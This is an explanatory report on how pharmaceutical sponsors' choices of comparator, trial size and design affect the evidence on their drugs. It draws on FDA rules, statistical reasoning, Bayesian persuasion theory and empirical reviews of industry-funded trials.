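# How drug companies' choices of comparator, dose, endpoint and trial size shape the evidence on their products

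## How drug trials are designed, paid for and read

A clinical trial is an experiment in which researchers give people a treatment and measure what happens to them. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rely on trials to decide whether a company may sell a new drug, and doctors rely on them to decide who should take it. The company or body that pays for a trial and controls its design is called the sponsor. In most cases, the sponsor is the company that wants to sell the drug. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) reports that industry funds an estimated 70% of trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average.

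Before the first patient enrols, a trial's sponsor must decide what the comparison group will receive and at what dose, which outcome will count, who may take part, how many people to enrol and how long the trial will last. Competent people can defend several answers to most of these questions, but the choices affect, sometimes greatly, how much anyone can learn from the trial.

### One drug, from first dose to pharmacy

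Before a company can test a possible antidepressant in people, it must send FDA an Investigational New Drug application. This contains the results of its animal tests, a general plan and a protocol for each study, which fixes in advance how the trial will run. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, the protocol must state whom the trial will admit and exclude, roughly how many patients it needs, what kind of control group it will have, how the researchers will determine the dose, and what they will measure. The company drafts the application, often with academic advisers or a contract research organisation (a firm that runs trials for hire). Unless FDA objects within 30 days, the work may begin.

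Phase 1 is the first use of a drug in humans, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. The legal definitions in the eCFR's *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation* give the usual number of people as 20 to 80. Phase 2 is the first controlled test of whether the drug works in patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred of them. Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to several thousand. The trials on which approval will rest, usually in phase 3, are called pivotal trials. Oostrom notes that for an antidepressant, FDA recommends three to five controlled trials and testing the drug against both placebo and the current standard treatment.

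The company typically pays at each of these stages. *Design, reporting, and research focus of neurology and psychiatry drug trials (2020–2023)*, an analysis of the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, found that industry sponsored between 60 and 79% of the trials in phases 1 to 3 in these two fields. The company also knows more about the drug than anyone else by the time it plans phase 3, because it ran the earlier trials.

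When the pivotal trials have finished, the company files a marketing application, and FDA's reviewers judge the evidence in it as a whole. Trials run after approval are called phase 4. Oostrom writes that they are used to check safety and efficacy further, but also to provide marketing material and set the drug apart from its competitors. Merck ran one such trial of its painkiller Vioxx with the stated purpose of showing that it caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older drug. Merck's chief scientist counted the trial among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". Universities are more prominent at this stage, and they sponsored 64% of phase 4 trials in the neurology and psychiatry registry data. Each trial counts once in that figure, whether it has 40 patients or 10,000, so the figure is a poor guide to whose evidence reaches prescribers.

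### Who can object to the protocol

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve every study and every later change that affects safety, scope or scientific quality. Its main job is to protect the participants. The FDA also reviews the protocol, but its formal power over design is limited.

FDA can stop a trial with an order known as a clinical hold. In phase 1 the grounds are mostly about safety, such as an unreasonable risk to the volunteers, unqualified investigators or too little information to judge the danger. In phases 2 and 3 the eCFR also allows a hold on one scientific ground, that the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". The sponsor states those objectives, however. A trial may be very well designed to show that a drug beats placebo after eight weeks, but leave open whether it beats what doctors already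 prescribe, or what happens in the second year. Unless FDA imposes a hold, its comments to the sponsor on the design are "solely advisory".

Similar rules apply to changes made after a trial starts. To raise the dose in a phase 3 trial or drop a control group, a sponsor must first submit the change to FDA and get the ethics committee's approval, but it does not need FDA's agreement.

FDA has influence over trial design because it can still refuse the application at the end. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars would like to know beforehand whether its design will be acceptable, and the end-of-phase-2 meeting is held for this purpose. Under the eCFR's *§ 312.47 Meetings*, the sponsor should send FDA its phase 3 plan and protocols at least a month before the meeting. The two sides try to agree on the design, and FDA records any agreement in minutes. Barring a significant scientific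 development, FDA will then presume that a trial run as agreed is sufficient in objective and design for approval.

A sponsor that wants a firmer commitment from FDA can ask for a special protocol assessment. Under the procedure described in FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the sponsor submits one complete protocol, justifies its dose, endpoints, control group and planned analysis, and usually receives an answer within 45 days. Agreement binds FDA on the critical elements of the design unless a substantial new scientific issue comes up, but it does not guarantee approval of the drug. If FDA disagrees, it sends a "No Agreement" letter, and the sponsor may still run the trial at its own risk. According to FDA Law Blog's *What's a Sponsor to Do?* (2021), a sponsor can formally appeal a No Agreement letter but not an ordinary dispute over phase 3 design. The blog's lawyers therefore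 suggest requesting an assessment even when the sponsor expects it to fail, to get a letter it can appeal.

The doctors who recruit the patients can push back as well. Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018), in *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, examined 200 phase 3 and 4 trials from leading medical journals, all funded entirely by industry and with at least one academic author. Funders and academics both took part in designing most of them. Of the 80 lead academic authors who answered a survey, 29 reported that academics had the final say on the design. One recalled advising the sponsor's team extensively, but said the sponsor did not need the steering committee's approval. Another said the sponsor had not wanted a placebo group but gave way when the academics insisted on one for safety reasons. Ten named a drug regulator as the main decision maker on the comparator,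 the outcomes or the whole design, but only two of those ten trials' published articles mentioned any input from a regulator. The proportions are uncertain because 120 of the 200 lead academic authors did not answer. Still, final authority over the design evidently varies from trial to trial, and readers of the published article often cannot tell who held it.

### Who sees the data

While a trial is running, the people conducting it should not know how the groups compare. A data monitoring committee, a small panel that is ideally independent of the sponsor, looks at interim results and can recommend stopping the trial. Afterwards, the company usually holds the data. In the trials that Rasmussen and colleagues studied, the funder took part in analysing the data in 146, and academic authors did so in 79. Most surveyed authors said they had access to the entire dataset, but one explained that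 this meant asking the company to run analyses on its own database.

Outsiders can usually read a clinical trial's protocol but cannot reanalyze its data. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) examined 600 heavily cited trials and found a full protocol available for 492. The raw data were already available to others for only 16 trials, including one of the 303 funded by industry alone.

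### What the numbers in a trial report mean

Randomization means that chance decides which patients get the drug. With enough patients, the groups will be similar in age, severity of illness and everything else, including things nobody measured, so a difference in outcome too large to be explained by chance suggests that the treatment caused it. Blinding means keeping patients, and if possible their doctors and the people who assess them, from knowing who received which treatment. The comparator is what the control group receives, which may be a placebo (an inert look-alike), another drug (an active comparator) or usual care. The endpoint is the outcome used to judge the treatment. In antidepressant trials, it is typically a score on a depression scale after some weeks.

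Suppose the antidepressant is on sale and doctors worry that it causes heart attacks. A trial gives 2,000 patients the drug and 2,000 a placebo, and follows them for two years. Thirty people on the drug and 20 on placebo have a heart attack, so the risks are 1.5% and 1.0%. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk ratio of 1.5. Many reports instead give a hazard ratio, which is the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. It takes account of when each event happened and of patients who left early. For both ratios, 1 means no difference between the groups.

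Ten extra heart attacks could be due to chance. The significance level is the risk researchers accept of announcing a difference when none exists, conventionally 5%. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. Here, with 50 heart attacks in total, the interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.85 to 2.6. Because this range includes 1, which means equal risk, the trial has found "no significant increase" in heart attacks, but the same data are also compatible with a doubling of the risk.

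Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. If the drug truly raises the risk from 1.0% to 1.5%, a trial with 2,000 patients in each group has only about a 30% chance of a significant result. Reaching 90% power would take about 10,400 patients in each group.

### How far a result should move a reader

The likelihood ratio puts a number on what a result is worth as evidence. It is the probability of getting that result if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by it:

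odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A result with a ratio of 1 should not change the reader's beliefs. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the result should change them, and in this sense the ratio measures how informative the result is.

A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that the antidepressant raises heart attack risk by half starts with odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Suppose a trial with 90% power then finds no significant harm. A harmful drug would produce this result 10% of the time. A harmless drug would produce it 97.5% of the time, because the conventional 5% of false alarms is split equally between apparent harm and apparent benefit. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.975, or about 0.10, so the odds fall to 0.044 and the probability of harm to about 4%. If the trial had only 20% power, the same result would lower the probability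 only to about 26%.

| | 90% power | 20% power |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in each group | about 10,400 | about 1,200 |
| Chance of "no significant harm" if the drug is harmful | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of "no significant harm" if it is harmless | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Probability of harm, before and after | 30%, then 4% | 30%, then 26% |

The sentence in the journal abstract could be identical in the two cases. A careful reader would notice the smaller trial's wide confidence interval and judge the result better than someone who saw only the conclusion, but people tend to repeat the conclusion without the interval.

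A finding of significant harm in the smaller trial would still deserve attention. Its likelihood ratio would be 0.20 / 0.025, or 8, enough to raise the reader's probability of harm from 30% to 77%. But on these assumptions the smaller trial would report significant harm only about 8% of the time, compared with 29% for the larger trial, and that difference might matter to a company with a product to protect.

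Power also depends on the size of the harm. If the drug tripled the risk, the trial with 1,200 patients in each group would have better than a 90% chance of detecting the increase, so failing to detect one would be good evidence against a harm that large. A clear win over placebo is likewise strong evidence that a drug works at all, but it may be very weak evidence that the drug works better than the one the patient is already taking. Good and mediocre drugs both beat placebo, so the likelihood ratio for that question can be close to 1.

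None of this requires breaking a rule. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) presents a 34-item checklist for trial protocols, under which the sponsor should disclose its authority over the design, its reasons for the comparator and the assumptions behind the sample size. The paper states that the checklist does not prescribe how to design a trial. A company can follow it fully and still choose an easy comparator, a convenient dose, a quick endpoint or unusually healthy patients, with a respectable scientific reason for each. The heart attack trial with 1,200 patients in each group is cheaper and faster than the large one, and it exposes fewer people to a drug under suspicion, which an ethics committee may count in its favour. FDA may find the trial adequate to its stated objective, even though its reassuring result has a likelihood ratio of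 0.82 and is therefore only weak evidence that the drug is safe.

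## What theory predicts a sponsor will choose

A sponsor choosing between a weak trial and a strong one has to guess how readers of the result will react. Economists call this problem Bayesian persuasion. An interested party tries to influence a decision maker, who updates beliefs rationally, by choosing a test whose result the party cannot alter. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the standard model with the example of a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The paper's numerical example applies equally well to a drug company and a regulator.

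### A test of whether the drug works

Suppose the company and the regulator both think there is a 30% chance that a drug works. The regulator will approve it if that probability reaches 50%. The company profits from approval whether or not the drug works.

With no trial, the regulator refuses. With a perfect trial, it approves 30% of the time. The company can do better with a trial that always passes a drug that works and sometimes passes one that doesn't. If an ineffective drug passes with probability q, then Bayes' rule gives

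probability that the drug works, after a pass = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

This is at least 0.5 if q is at most 3/7, or about 43%. The company wants as many passes as possible, so it chooses q = 3/7. The regulator then approves with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, twice as often as under a perfect trial.

Out of 100 such drugs, 30 work and all 30 pass, but 30 of the 70 useless ones pass too. The regulator is not deceived when it approves these 60 drugs, because it knows that half of them are useless. Refusing them would be no better, since each is as likely to work as not. The regulator makes the right decision on 70 of the 100 drugs, the same number as if it had refused them all without reading any trial reports. The trial is informative (a pass has a likelihood ratio of 7/3), but the company captures all of the benefit.

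Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the pattern holds generally for choices of this kind. When the regulator refuses a drug, it is certain that the drug is ineffective, because the company would lose approvals by choosing a trial that failed effective drugs. When the regulator approves a drug, it is barely persuaded, because if it were more confident than it needed to be, the company could have chosen a trial that passed more drugs. A more demanding regulator therefore gets a better trial. If it insisted on 90% confidence, the company's best trial would pass only about 5% of ineffective drugs, and the approval rate would fall to 33%.

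### A test of whether the drug is harmful

Now suppose the drug is on sale and both sides think there is a 40% chance that it causes heart attacks. The regulator will clear it if a study brings that probability down to 25% or less. Here the company wants a study that never raises a false alarm and sometimes misses a real harm. If the study misses a real harm with probability m, then

probability of harm, after a clean result = 0.4m / (0.4m + 0.6)

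This equals 0.25 when m is 0.5. So the company picks a study with 50% power, and the regulator clears the drug 80% of the time, compared with 60% with a perfect study.

If the regulator had initially put the probability of harm at 20%, it would have cleared the drug without a study. A study could not improve the company's position, and an informative one might lead the regulator to reject the drug, so the company would prefer not to run one. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's terms, persuasion cannot help a sender when the receiver would already take the action the sender prefers. A company therefore has the least reason to study a drug that is already widely trusted.

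Allowing for the usual 2.5% false-alarm rate changes the company's best choice only slightly, to about 51% power. In the earlier heart attack example, this would take about 3,900 patients per group.

The result changes much more if readers treat "no significant harm" as "safe" regardless of the trial's statistical power. Each row of this table starts from a 40% probability of harm.

| Power of the study | Patients in each group | Chance of a clean result | Probability of harm after a clean result | How often a careful regulator clears the drug | How often a reader who ignores power does |
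|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 1,200 | 90.5% | 35% | never | 90.5% |
| 51% | about 3,900 | 78% | 25% | 78% | 78% |
| 90% | about 10,400 | 62.5% | 6% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

A company whose study will be judged by a careful regulator has reason to make it strong enough, because it gains nothing from a study that is too weak. But if readers ignore statistical power, the company does best by running the weakest study that still looks respectable.

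Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, prove more generally that when someone else will apply a fixed rule, such as a significance test, to the data, more informative data can leave the experimenter worse off by the experimenter's own standards. It is then rational to prefer less information. This can happen even to an experimenter who wants the correct decision, so a preference for weaker data does not by itself prove bad faith.

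### What the model takes for granted

The regulator in the model knows the trial's design, learns the result and reasons correctly about both. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider drug trials an especially clear case because companies must submit designs to the FDA beforehand and journals require public registration before the first patient enrols.

A company would lose by hiding a study's design from a rational reader, who would assume the study was as weak as possible and give a clean result no weight. A company that had run a decent study would therefore want to publish the study's statistical power.

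Disclosure matters less than one might expect, provided that readers know what the company could have hidden. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same when the company can conceal results, as long as it cannot falsify them and the regulator knows which test it ran. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) lets the sender, here the company, repeat an experiment and show only the best outcome. If the sender wants the same decision whatever the truth, some experiment still produces the same distribution of beliefs as in the standard model. In the efficacy example, a company able to run two trials and report the better one could use trials that each pass about 24% of ineffective drugs, so that about 3/7 of ineffective drugs would pass at least one. A regulator that knew the company could run two trials would be as well informed as before, but one that believed it was seeing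 the only trial would be badly misled.

The assumption of shared beliefs is also doubtful, because the company has run the earlier trials. If it is privately 90% sure that its drug works and the regulator is still only 30% sure, it expects approval 90% of the time from a perfect trial and 94% from the trial that passes 3/7 of bad drugs, so it has little to gain from the weaker trial. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, study open disagreements of this sort and find conditions under which persuasion benefits the persuader for almost any pair of differing beliefs, even where it would not if beliefs were shared.

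When a company's confidence in its drug is private, its choice of trial partly reveals that confidence. A company with doubts will avoid a demanding trial that a confident company is willing to risk. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) analyzes this for senders who pay for their experiments. As long as good news doesn't cost too much more to produce than bad news, every type of sender except the least confident chooses a more informative experiment than it would if its confidence were public. This is the best theoretical reason to expect sponsors to run stronger trials than the basic model implies, but it requires an audience that notices when a company chooses an easy trial and asks why.

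Laboratory evidence suggests that the problem lies with audiences. In an experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants playing a "researcher" could use private information to select a sample, and those playing an "evaluator" decided whether to approve. The researchers behaved as theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. Judging every option by its worst case, without relying on prior beliefs, does not solve the problem either. *Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2026) gives an example in which a policymaker who does this would reject a treatment after seeing the full data but adopt it after seeing an accurate, incomplete summary.

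### The trials a company can actually run

No company can design a trial that passes every good drug and exactly three-sevenths of bad ones. *Experimental Persuasion* (Ball and Espín-Sánchez, 2021) therefore limits the sender to a set of feasible experiments, which may differ in cost. It also allows for readers who do not follow Bayes' rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model is the special case in which every experiment is feasible.

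In drug trials, convention fixes the false-positive rate, so an ineffective drug has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit. The company mainly controls power, through the number of patients. In the efficacy example, if the regulator approves on a significant result, the chance of approval is 0.3 × power + 0.7 × 0.025, which rises from 17% at 50% power to 29% at 90% power. *Persuasion Through Trial Design* (Arcuri, 2021) makes the general point that a sponsor maximises its chance of a significant result by using the whole permitted false-positive rate and driving false negatives to zero. In a harm study, by contrast, the chance of finding no significant harm falls as power rises. The same significance rule therefore gives a company reason to run high-powered tests of benefit and low-powered tests of harm, even if it treats the two questions alike in every other way.

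A company that doubts its own drug, by contrast, has a reason to run a small trial. Suppose a drug helps 40% of patients and a regulator will approve it if more than half of the patients in the trial improve. The drug has about a 2% chance of passing a trial with 101 patients, but a 40% chance of passing a trial with one. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) derives this pattern for regulators that use a significance threshold. A company whose product is worse than the existing standard chooses the smallest trial allowed, if it runs one at all, because more patients would cost more and make a lucky result less likely.

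The 2.5% limit applies only to the question the trial addresses. Mediocre drugs also beat placebo, so a company that chooses its comparator regains much of the freedom it loses to the limit. Choosing the dose and endpoint has the same effect.

Regulators can restrict a company's choices by requiring tests of their own. In the efficacy example, suppose every drug had to face a trial that passed all good drugs and 20% of bad ones. The company could then achieve an approval rate of at most 44%, whatever other trials it ran. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck, 2021) shows how easily an exemption can defeat such a requirement. In its model, the company designs a first experiment, and the outcome determines which of two regulator-set experiments comes next. If one of those two is uninformative, the company does as well as if there were no requirement. It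 designs the first experiment so that only drugs already known to be bad go on to the informative experiment, and all the others go to the uninformative one.

### Who decides when the research is finished

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that pays for research whose results arrive gradually and in public. The company controls only whether to continue or stop. The paper compares three arrangements and matches each to a period of American drug regulation.

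In the early twentieth century, companies decided when to bring a drug to market, and doctors could only adopt or reject it. A company in this position stops its research as soon as the evidence favours adoption. If research is free and delay does the company no harm, the outcome is the same as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, with no good drugs rejected and too many bad ones adopted. This holds even if the company does not commit to a design in advance.

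The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 led to a system in which FDA could ask for more evidence if the first submission did not satisfy it. The regulator benefits from extra research and does not pay for it, so it asks for more than the minimum. Companies anticipate this and abandon doubtful drugs sooner. After the 1962 amendments, FDA could set its standard before research began. Henry and Ottaviani find that a regulator that can commit to a standard in advance should set it somewhat lower than the one it would otherwise end up demanding. The lower standard keeps companies from giving up too early, and both sides are better off than when neither can commit.

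In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a regulator that commits in advance gets full information and makes no errors if research is free. But trials are expensive, and when costs are high enough, society does better by leaving the decision to the company, because strict regulators lose too many good drugs. This is a serious argument against simply demanding more evidence, although the model counts the company's profit as part of social welfare. It also addresses only how much research gets done, since the company in the model cannot pick a flattering comparator or a convenient endpoint.

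### Approval rules that anticipate the applicant

Another line of work concerns companies that know whether their drugs work, and what standard of evidence would deter those with useless drugs from running trials. A company with a useless drug still has a small chance of passing by luck, so its expected gain is that chance multiplied by the value of approval, minus the cost of the trial. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, shows that a regulator can deter all such companies by setting the false-positive rate equal to the trial's cost divided by the value of approval. He puts this ratio at around 15% for an average phase 3 trial, so the conventional 2.5% should easily deter the average company with a useless drug.

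Averages, however, can obscure the incentive to test potential blockbusters. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, consider a $10 million trial that passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless. The approval standard in this example is looser than FDA's usual practice, which Hossain and colleagues describe as two successful trials or one with a much stricter threshold. If the company had to pass two such trials, and ran the second only after passing the first, it would expect to lose about $8 million on a useless drug even with approval worth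 $1 billion.

Bates and colleagues propose that the regulator cap a company's revenue at the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 when the drug is useless. A likelihood ratio is one such measure. In the $10 million trial, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 16 and would allow up to $160 million in revenue, while a failure would allow about $2 million. On average, a company with a useless drug would just recover its costs and one with an effective drug would be allowed about $128 million, so companies would profit from informative trials.

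These rules require the regulator to know something about costs or revenues. *Designing Persuasive Experiments* (Adusumilli and Vemulapati, 2026) proposes an approach that avoids this. The regulator sets a minimum level of expected social welfare, and the company can design any trial that meets it. In simulations based on past clinical trials, this approach needed over 48% fewer patients on average than classical designs that achieved the same welfare.

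All of these deterrents work only if the company needs to pass the test. They do little about a suspected harm in a drug already on the market, because a company that expects an unfavorable result can choose not to run the study.

### Predictions that trial data could contradict

If the models are roughly right, we would expect companies to give trials meant to win approval enough statistical power that a drug that works rarely fails. We would expect them to make the trials easier to pass through their choice of comparator, dose and endpoint instead, within the limits of what the regulator will accept.

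Theory predicts that studies of harm will be comparatively weak. When doctors and regulators already presume that a drug is safe, its maker is unlikely to volunteer a study that could change their minds. When suspicion is high enough that the company needs a result showing no harm, it is likely to run a study about as strong as its audience demands, or a weaker one if the audience does not check statistical power.

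A small safety trial is poor evidence on its own that a company is strategically limiting what it learns about harm, because a company with nothing to hide might also balk at enrolling 20,000 patients. A better test is what happens when a regulator specifies how large a harm a trial must rule out. Companies that choose trial size strategically should enlarge their trials only to about the size the rule requires, and trials of drugs outside the rule should not change. If companies were already running the most informative trials they could afford, the rule would change little. Comparing the success rates of company-funded and independent trials is less decisive, since companies may also have better drugs or leave their failures unpublished.

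Companies also know things about their drugs that outsiders don't. Theory predicts that those most confident in their drugs will choose harder tests than anyone requires, such as a direct comparison with the best existing treatment at its proper dose, but only where regulators or doctors would think less of a company that avoided such a test.

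## The choice of comparator and who makes it

The comparator determines what a trial can show. A trial against placebo tests whether a drug works at all, but a prescribing doctor usually wants to know whether patients do better on it than on a treatment they could already get, which a trial against an active comparator can test.

Testing whether a new drug beats the standard treatment costs much more than testing whether it beats placebo, because the trial needs many more patients. Suppose 35% of depressed patients improve on placebo, 50% on the standard antidepressant and 55% on a new drug. A trial would need about 125 patients in each group for a 90% chance of showing that the new drug beats placebo, but about 2,100 in each group for the same chance of showing that it beats the standard drug.

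In a trial with 500 patients in each group, a drug that helps 45% of patients, and so is worse than the standard one, would have a 90% chance of beating placebo. A drug that helps 55% would almost certainly win. A win is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely for the better drug as for the worse one, so it is weak evidence of how a new drug compares with the standard one. The size of the win helps somewhat, but readers then have to compare it with results from the standard drug's own trials, which probably enrolled different patients in different years.

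### Why regulators accept placebo

The main scientific argument for using a placebo is that a trial of two active drugs may be impossible to interpret if they produce similar results. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have, because the patients were only mildly ill and would have recovered anyway or because many stopped taking their tablets. Without a placebo group, a trial has no direct check on its ability to tell an effective drug from an ineffective one, which regulators call assay sensitivity.

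The problem is serious in fields where effective drugs often fail to beat placebo. Suppose the standard antidepressant beats placebo in only half of all trials, and no drug could have done so in the other half. A large trial then finds no difference between a new drug and the standard one. A new drug as good as the standard would produce this result every time and a useless one would produce it half the time, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the hypothesis that the new drug works is only 2. In a placebo-controlled trial, the good drug would beat placebo half the time and the useless one 2.5% of the time, so beating placebo would give a likelihood ratio of 20.

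This argument does not apply when the new drug clearly beats the standard one, because finding a difference shows that the trial was able to detect one. It matters most in trials meant to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one, which also depend on how much worse the new drug can be and still count as about as good. A company can solve the problem by putting the new drug, the standard drug and placebo in one trial. If the standard drug fails to beat placebo, readers can tell that the trial lacked assay sensitivity. But a third group adds to the cost, and the results will be bad publicity for the company if its drug does worse than the standard one.

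The ethical objection to placebo is that some patients go without a treatment known to work. *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, which says researchers should test a new treatment against the best proven one where applicable. The declaration allows exceptions for sound methodological reasons if patients face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. Few people would object to a placebo for a mild headache, but withholding an effective epilepsy drug is much harder to justify.

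There is an ethical argument for the smaller trial too. In the example above, 250 patients are enough to learn whether the new antidepressant works, whereas comparing it with the standard drug would mean giving an unproven drug to 2,100 people.

Cancer researchers often avoid withholding treatment by giving everyone the existing drugs and adding the new one for half the patients. *Duration of treatment in oncology clinical trials* (Haslam, Olivier and colleagues, 2022) examined 179 approvals of drugs for advanced cancer. In 99, the company had either used a placebo or added its drug to a treatment that both groups received. An add-on trial can show that adding the new drug helps, but not whether it could replace an old one.

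### What companies choose

*Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (Lathyris, Patsopoulos and colleagues, 2010) examined 577 randomized trials registered in 2006 and involving the 15 companies with the most registered trials. About a third (187) used placebo, 105 compared doses or ways of giving the same product, and about half (285) used some other active control. But all the treatments compared belonged to a single company in 47% of those 285 trials, and in 67% of the whole sample.

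Companies sometimes tested their drugs against a rival's, but rarely ran those trials together with the rival. Among trials with two or more industry sponsors, only 18 compared drugs developed by different companies, and most joint sponsors were co-owners of one product. A rival that helped write the protocol would have every reason to insist on a fair dose and suitable patients for its own drug.

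Active comparators appear to be rarer in children's psychiatry and neurology. *The Effects of Industry Sponsorship on Comparator Selection in Trial Registrations* (Dunn, Mandl and colleagues, 2013) examined 228 drug trials for six conditions, including attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), epilepsy and depression. Only 11% had an active drug comparator, including trials that also used a placebo. Another 45% used placebo alone, and the remaining 44% had neither. Among trials with industry funding, 8% had an active comparator, compared with 17% of the others.

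Dunn and colleagues accept that placebo is the right choice where no drug has yet proved effective, where patients respond strongly to placebo, or where doctors doubt the standard treatment. Autism is the obvious case in their sample, and none of its 47 trials used an active comparator. Most of those trials had no industry funding, so including them makes the gap between industry-funded and other trials look smaller. Without them, 9% of industry-funded trials and 25% of the others used an active comparator. The lack of active comparators is harder to justify in epilepsy. FDA had already approved 57% of the epilepsy drugs under study, yet only 2 of 38 trials compared one drug with another, and neither had industry funding.

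A single kind of funder, either industry or non-industry, had paid for all the trials of 73% of the drugs and of 19 of the 21 different head-to-head comparisons. Outsiders therefore seldom repeated a company's comparison to see whether they got the same result.

Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, found a similar pattern for biologics, which are drugs, such as antibodies and vaccines, derived from living organisms. They reviewed 157 trials published in three leading medical journals from 2018 to 2020. According to the counts in their table, 68% of industry-funded trials used placebo or no comparator, compared with 49% of trials without industry funding. Their abstract gives 78% for the industry-funded trials, but the significance test they report is consistent with the table.

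The industry-funded trials in this sample also had a positive main result more often than the others (85% compared with 67%). The use of placebos does not seem to explain the gap, because industry-funded trials did nearly as well against active comparators (85% positive) as against placebo or no treatment (89%). Companies may run active comparisons mainly when they are confident of winning, as the theory of persuasion would suggest, or they may pick comparators that are easy to beat.

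### Weak comparators in cancer trials

Cancer is the best field for finding weak active comparators, because guidelines state which treatment doctors should give at each stage of a disease. Hilal, Sonbol and Prasad (2019), in *Analysis of Control Arm Quality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, examined 143 cancer drug approvals that the FDA granted between January 2013 and July 2018. A third of these (48) rested on trials with no control group. The other 95 rested on randomized trials, and 16 of them (17%) relied on trials with a suboptimal control arm. In some of these trials, the sponsor let doctors choose the control treatment from a list that omitted a recommended drug. In others, the control group received a drug that earlier trials had shown to be inferior to an available alternative.

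*Analysis of the adequacy of control arms in oncology randomised clinical trials* (2023), a larger review that compared companies with academic researchers, covers 387 phase 3 trials published between 2017 and 2021. It classifies 43 of the control arms (11%) as suboptimal. Of these, 24 were suboptimal from the start and 19 became outdated during recruitment.

| | Industry-sponsored trials | Academic trials |
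|---|---|---|
| Control arm suboptimal from the start | 9.3% | 1.9% |
| Control arm outdated during recruitment | 7.9% | 0.6% |

Adding the rows gives about 17% for industry and 2.5% for academics. Trials with suboptimal control arms were also more likely to have positive results. According to Zhang and colleagues' account of these figures, 33 of the 43 did (77%), compared with 177 of the other 344 (51%).

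Weak comparators probably explain only part of that difference. A control arm becomes outdated when a better treatment arrives, and that treatment sometimes works in the same way as the drug on trial. The trial may then succeed because the whole class of drugs is effective. This explanation is less likely for control arms that were suboptimal from the start, and for those the link with positive results was weaker and could have been due to chance (p = 0.09).

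Zhang and colleagues found no significant link in China. They checked 453 cancer trials against the treatment guidelines in force when an ethics committee approved each one, and judged 60 control arms (13%) suboptimal. Some departures were large. One trial gave control patients with HER2-positive breast cancer a placebo and a chemotherapy drug, although the guideline preferred drugs that target HER2. In a much smaller departure, another trial gave its control group gemcitabine with oxaliplatin instead of the recommended gemcitabine with cisplatin. They did not assess doses, so they would have counted the right drug at too low a dose as an optimal comparator.

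Only 12 of the 60 trials with suboptimal controls had published results. All 12 were positive, compared with 78 of the 93 other trials with results (84%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208). Since even 12 positive results out of 12 did not reach significance, the comparison could not have shown that suboptimal controls help sponsors, and we can learn very little from the lack of a significant difference.

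The reviews of cancer trials also don't distinguish debatable choices of comparator from indefensible ones. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* discusses an example of each in prostate cancer. The makers of abiraterone and enzalutamide first tested them against placebo in men whose cancer had progressed after chemotherapy. Doctors had several modestly effective treatments for these men, so the paper considers placebo acceptable but open to debate, and suggests that a treatment of the doctor's choice might have been more realistic. The companies then tested the same drugs against placebo in men who had not yet had chemotherapy, and the paper considers placebo inappropriate in those trials.

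### Standards that differ and change

Sponsors can reply that there is often no single standard of care. Treatments differ between countries, and new ones may arrive during a trial. Of the 16 approvals that Hilal and colleagues criticised, 15 rested on international trials. Zhang and colleagues give the example of early lung cancer at high risk of returning. American guidelines accepted either observation or drug treatment after surgery, while Chinese guidelines did not recommend chemotherapy, so a control group on chemotherapy would have fitted only the American guidelines.

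This defence is fair for some trials, but it does not apply to the 24 control arms in the 387-trial review that were suboptimal from the beginning. Hilal and colleagues also judged each control by what was known a year before enrolment started, so they did not penalise companies for later advances. Academic researchers face changing standards too, and their control arms rarely became outdated, although this may be because they work in slower-moving fields.

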